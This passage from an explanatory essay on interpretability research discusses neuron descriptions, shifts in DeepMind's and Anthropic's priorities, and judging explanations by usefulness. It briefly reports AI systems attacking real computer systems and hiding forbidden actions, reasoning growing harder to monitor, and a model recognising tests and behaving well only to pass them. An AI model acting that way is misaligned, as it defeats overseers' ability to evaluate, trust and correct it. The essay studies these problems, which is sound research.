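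*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. The first test ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. A description that covers only strong activations may therefore still cover most of what matters. This does not mean that the model could work with only 8 per cent of its neurons, because the remaining activations belong to different neurons on different texts.

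They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model received the description and had to use it:

- It could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with random text.
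- When it simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy for a neuron with a narrow topic. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a judge can separate the passages that activate it from random text without knowing whether it responds to the state, to mountains or to place names in general. Using passages about Utah instead of random text would make the test harder. The simulation is a harder test because the description has to supply values that the rest of the network can use, though only where the neuron is strongly active.

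None of these scores shows that neurons are better parts than the alternatives, which would require comparing them with other directions in the same activations. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines in their analysis of modes. If random directions, which mix many neurons, also had only a few modes, the grouping method would be finding order in anything, much as sparse autoencoders find readable features in random networks. The written descriptions need the same comparison, since 95 per cent accuracy would mean little if agents could describe random directions equally well.

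### What readable neurons would leave open

Cammarata's essay drew both excitement and sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* reports three of the critical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata himself says some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

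Potts and Hilton spoke before the November paper came out. Its measurements address part of the first complaint, but it does less to address the second, because even a good dictionary of neurons doesn't explain how thousands of them together produce an answer.

The argument also mixes the claim that neurons are hard to read with the claim that the network uses superposition, though either can be true without the other. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes how a neuron can respond to several things without superposition, for example when a network's features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with its neurons. Cammarata may therefore be right that confusing neurons are poor evidence for superposition. But readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere. The "utions" connection in Anthropic's small model runs from a token to a logit through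 the residual stream, without passing through any neuron. Cammarata's finding and Anthropic's can both be true, and someone who could read every neuron would still have to work out which of the connections between them matter.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools to businesses, has a commercial interest in the answer. The technology podcast Latent Space reported that the company had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The Qwen models are open, so researchers with no stake in Goodfire can repeat the tests.

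### Two laboratories change course

While Goodfire grew more hopeful about reading whole networks, others had given up on the idea or put it aside. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the general case against it in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* in May 2025. They argued that large neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour seldom reduces to simple mechanisms that a person can follow. They thought researchers should start with patterns across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties, and go into detail only where it helps.

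The argument is a plausible forecast, but it does not settle how far researchers can find mechanisms in particular cases. The copying heads and the clock algorithm are real mechanisms in complex networks. The argument is stronger against the hope of a complete account, which the eight million connections of a one-layer model already make look difficult.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that rapid progress in AI had offered new problems to work on, and that the field's record was mixed, since its useful applications had come from very incomplete understanding while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The paper does not rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time. However, according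 to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Their main example of what went wrong is their own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. They spent months getting the autoencoders to reconstruct activations more accurately with few active features. The scores rose, but nobody could say what a given error meant for understanding the model. They learned more by testing a concrete prediction. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not.

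A comment under the post, evidently by Hendrycks, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter took the opposite side, arguing that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its applications. The DeepMind programme leaves room for exploration, but asks researchers to limit the time they spend on it and then check the result on a measurable task.

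Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on decomposing models into readable parts and explaining how those parts produce behaviour. Over the past year it had turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

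Lindsey's first reasons have more to do with need than with disappointment. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and they can't wait for a full account of the network.

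The two changes therefore differ as evidence about reverse-engineering. DeepMind's team reports that it learned less from a particular approach than it had hoped. Anthropic's reasons would justify a change of priorities even if full decomposition were going well, so they provide little evidence about whether it can succeed.

### Usefulness as a standard

The DeepMind team instead proposes judging an explanation by what one can do with it. Researchers choose a proxy task that has a measurable result and resembles the problem they ultimately care about. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and turn to more complicated ones only when those fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this "method minimalism". Researchers credit an interpretability method only for its improvement over the best simple method.

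The post's main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, a technique known as steering, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

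This standard protects against some of the hazards of circuit search. An explanation that fits a subgraph by accident is unlikely to help with a task that wasn't used in the search. Requiring explanations to beat simple methods also exposes elaborate ones that add nothing, as it did with the sparse autoencoder classifiers. Faithfulness scores can't expose these, because they compare a circuit only with the model.

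But a method can be useful even if its explanation is wrong. ROME reliably changes a model's facts, although its success is almost no evidence of where the model stored them. The Sonnet direction was useful to the people testing the model whether or not it captured exactly how the model recognises a test. The rate of bad behaviour could also have risen because subtracting the direction made the model less cautious in general. Subtracting random directions of equal strength would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but it would not rule out that the chosen direction represents caution. Researchers would have to check separately that subtracting the direction changes the model's judgement about whether it is in a test, and that it doesn't change the model's behaviour where the model already believes the situation is real.

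A correct explanation can also be useless. The clock account of how a network does modular addition has passed unusually strict tests, but anyone can predict the network's answers by doing the addition. When a simple method outperforms an explanation on a task, this shows that the task did not require knowledge of the mechanism, but the explanation may still be accurate. For this reason, *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that comparisons with simple methods select for work that beats those methods rather than work that produces understanding.

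An explanation's usefulness on a task is evidence about the model's mechanism when rival explanations predict different results on that task. The bracket circuit did well at one such task, finding inputs that make a model fail. Someone trying long lists without the circuit might have found the same errors, so the circuit may not have beaten the simplest method. The errors still distinguish two explanations. The model's depth signal should shrink in proportion to the length of the list if the model averages over the text, whereas length should make no difference if it keeps an exact count.
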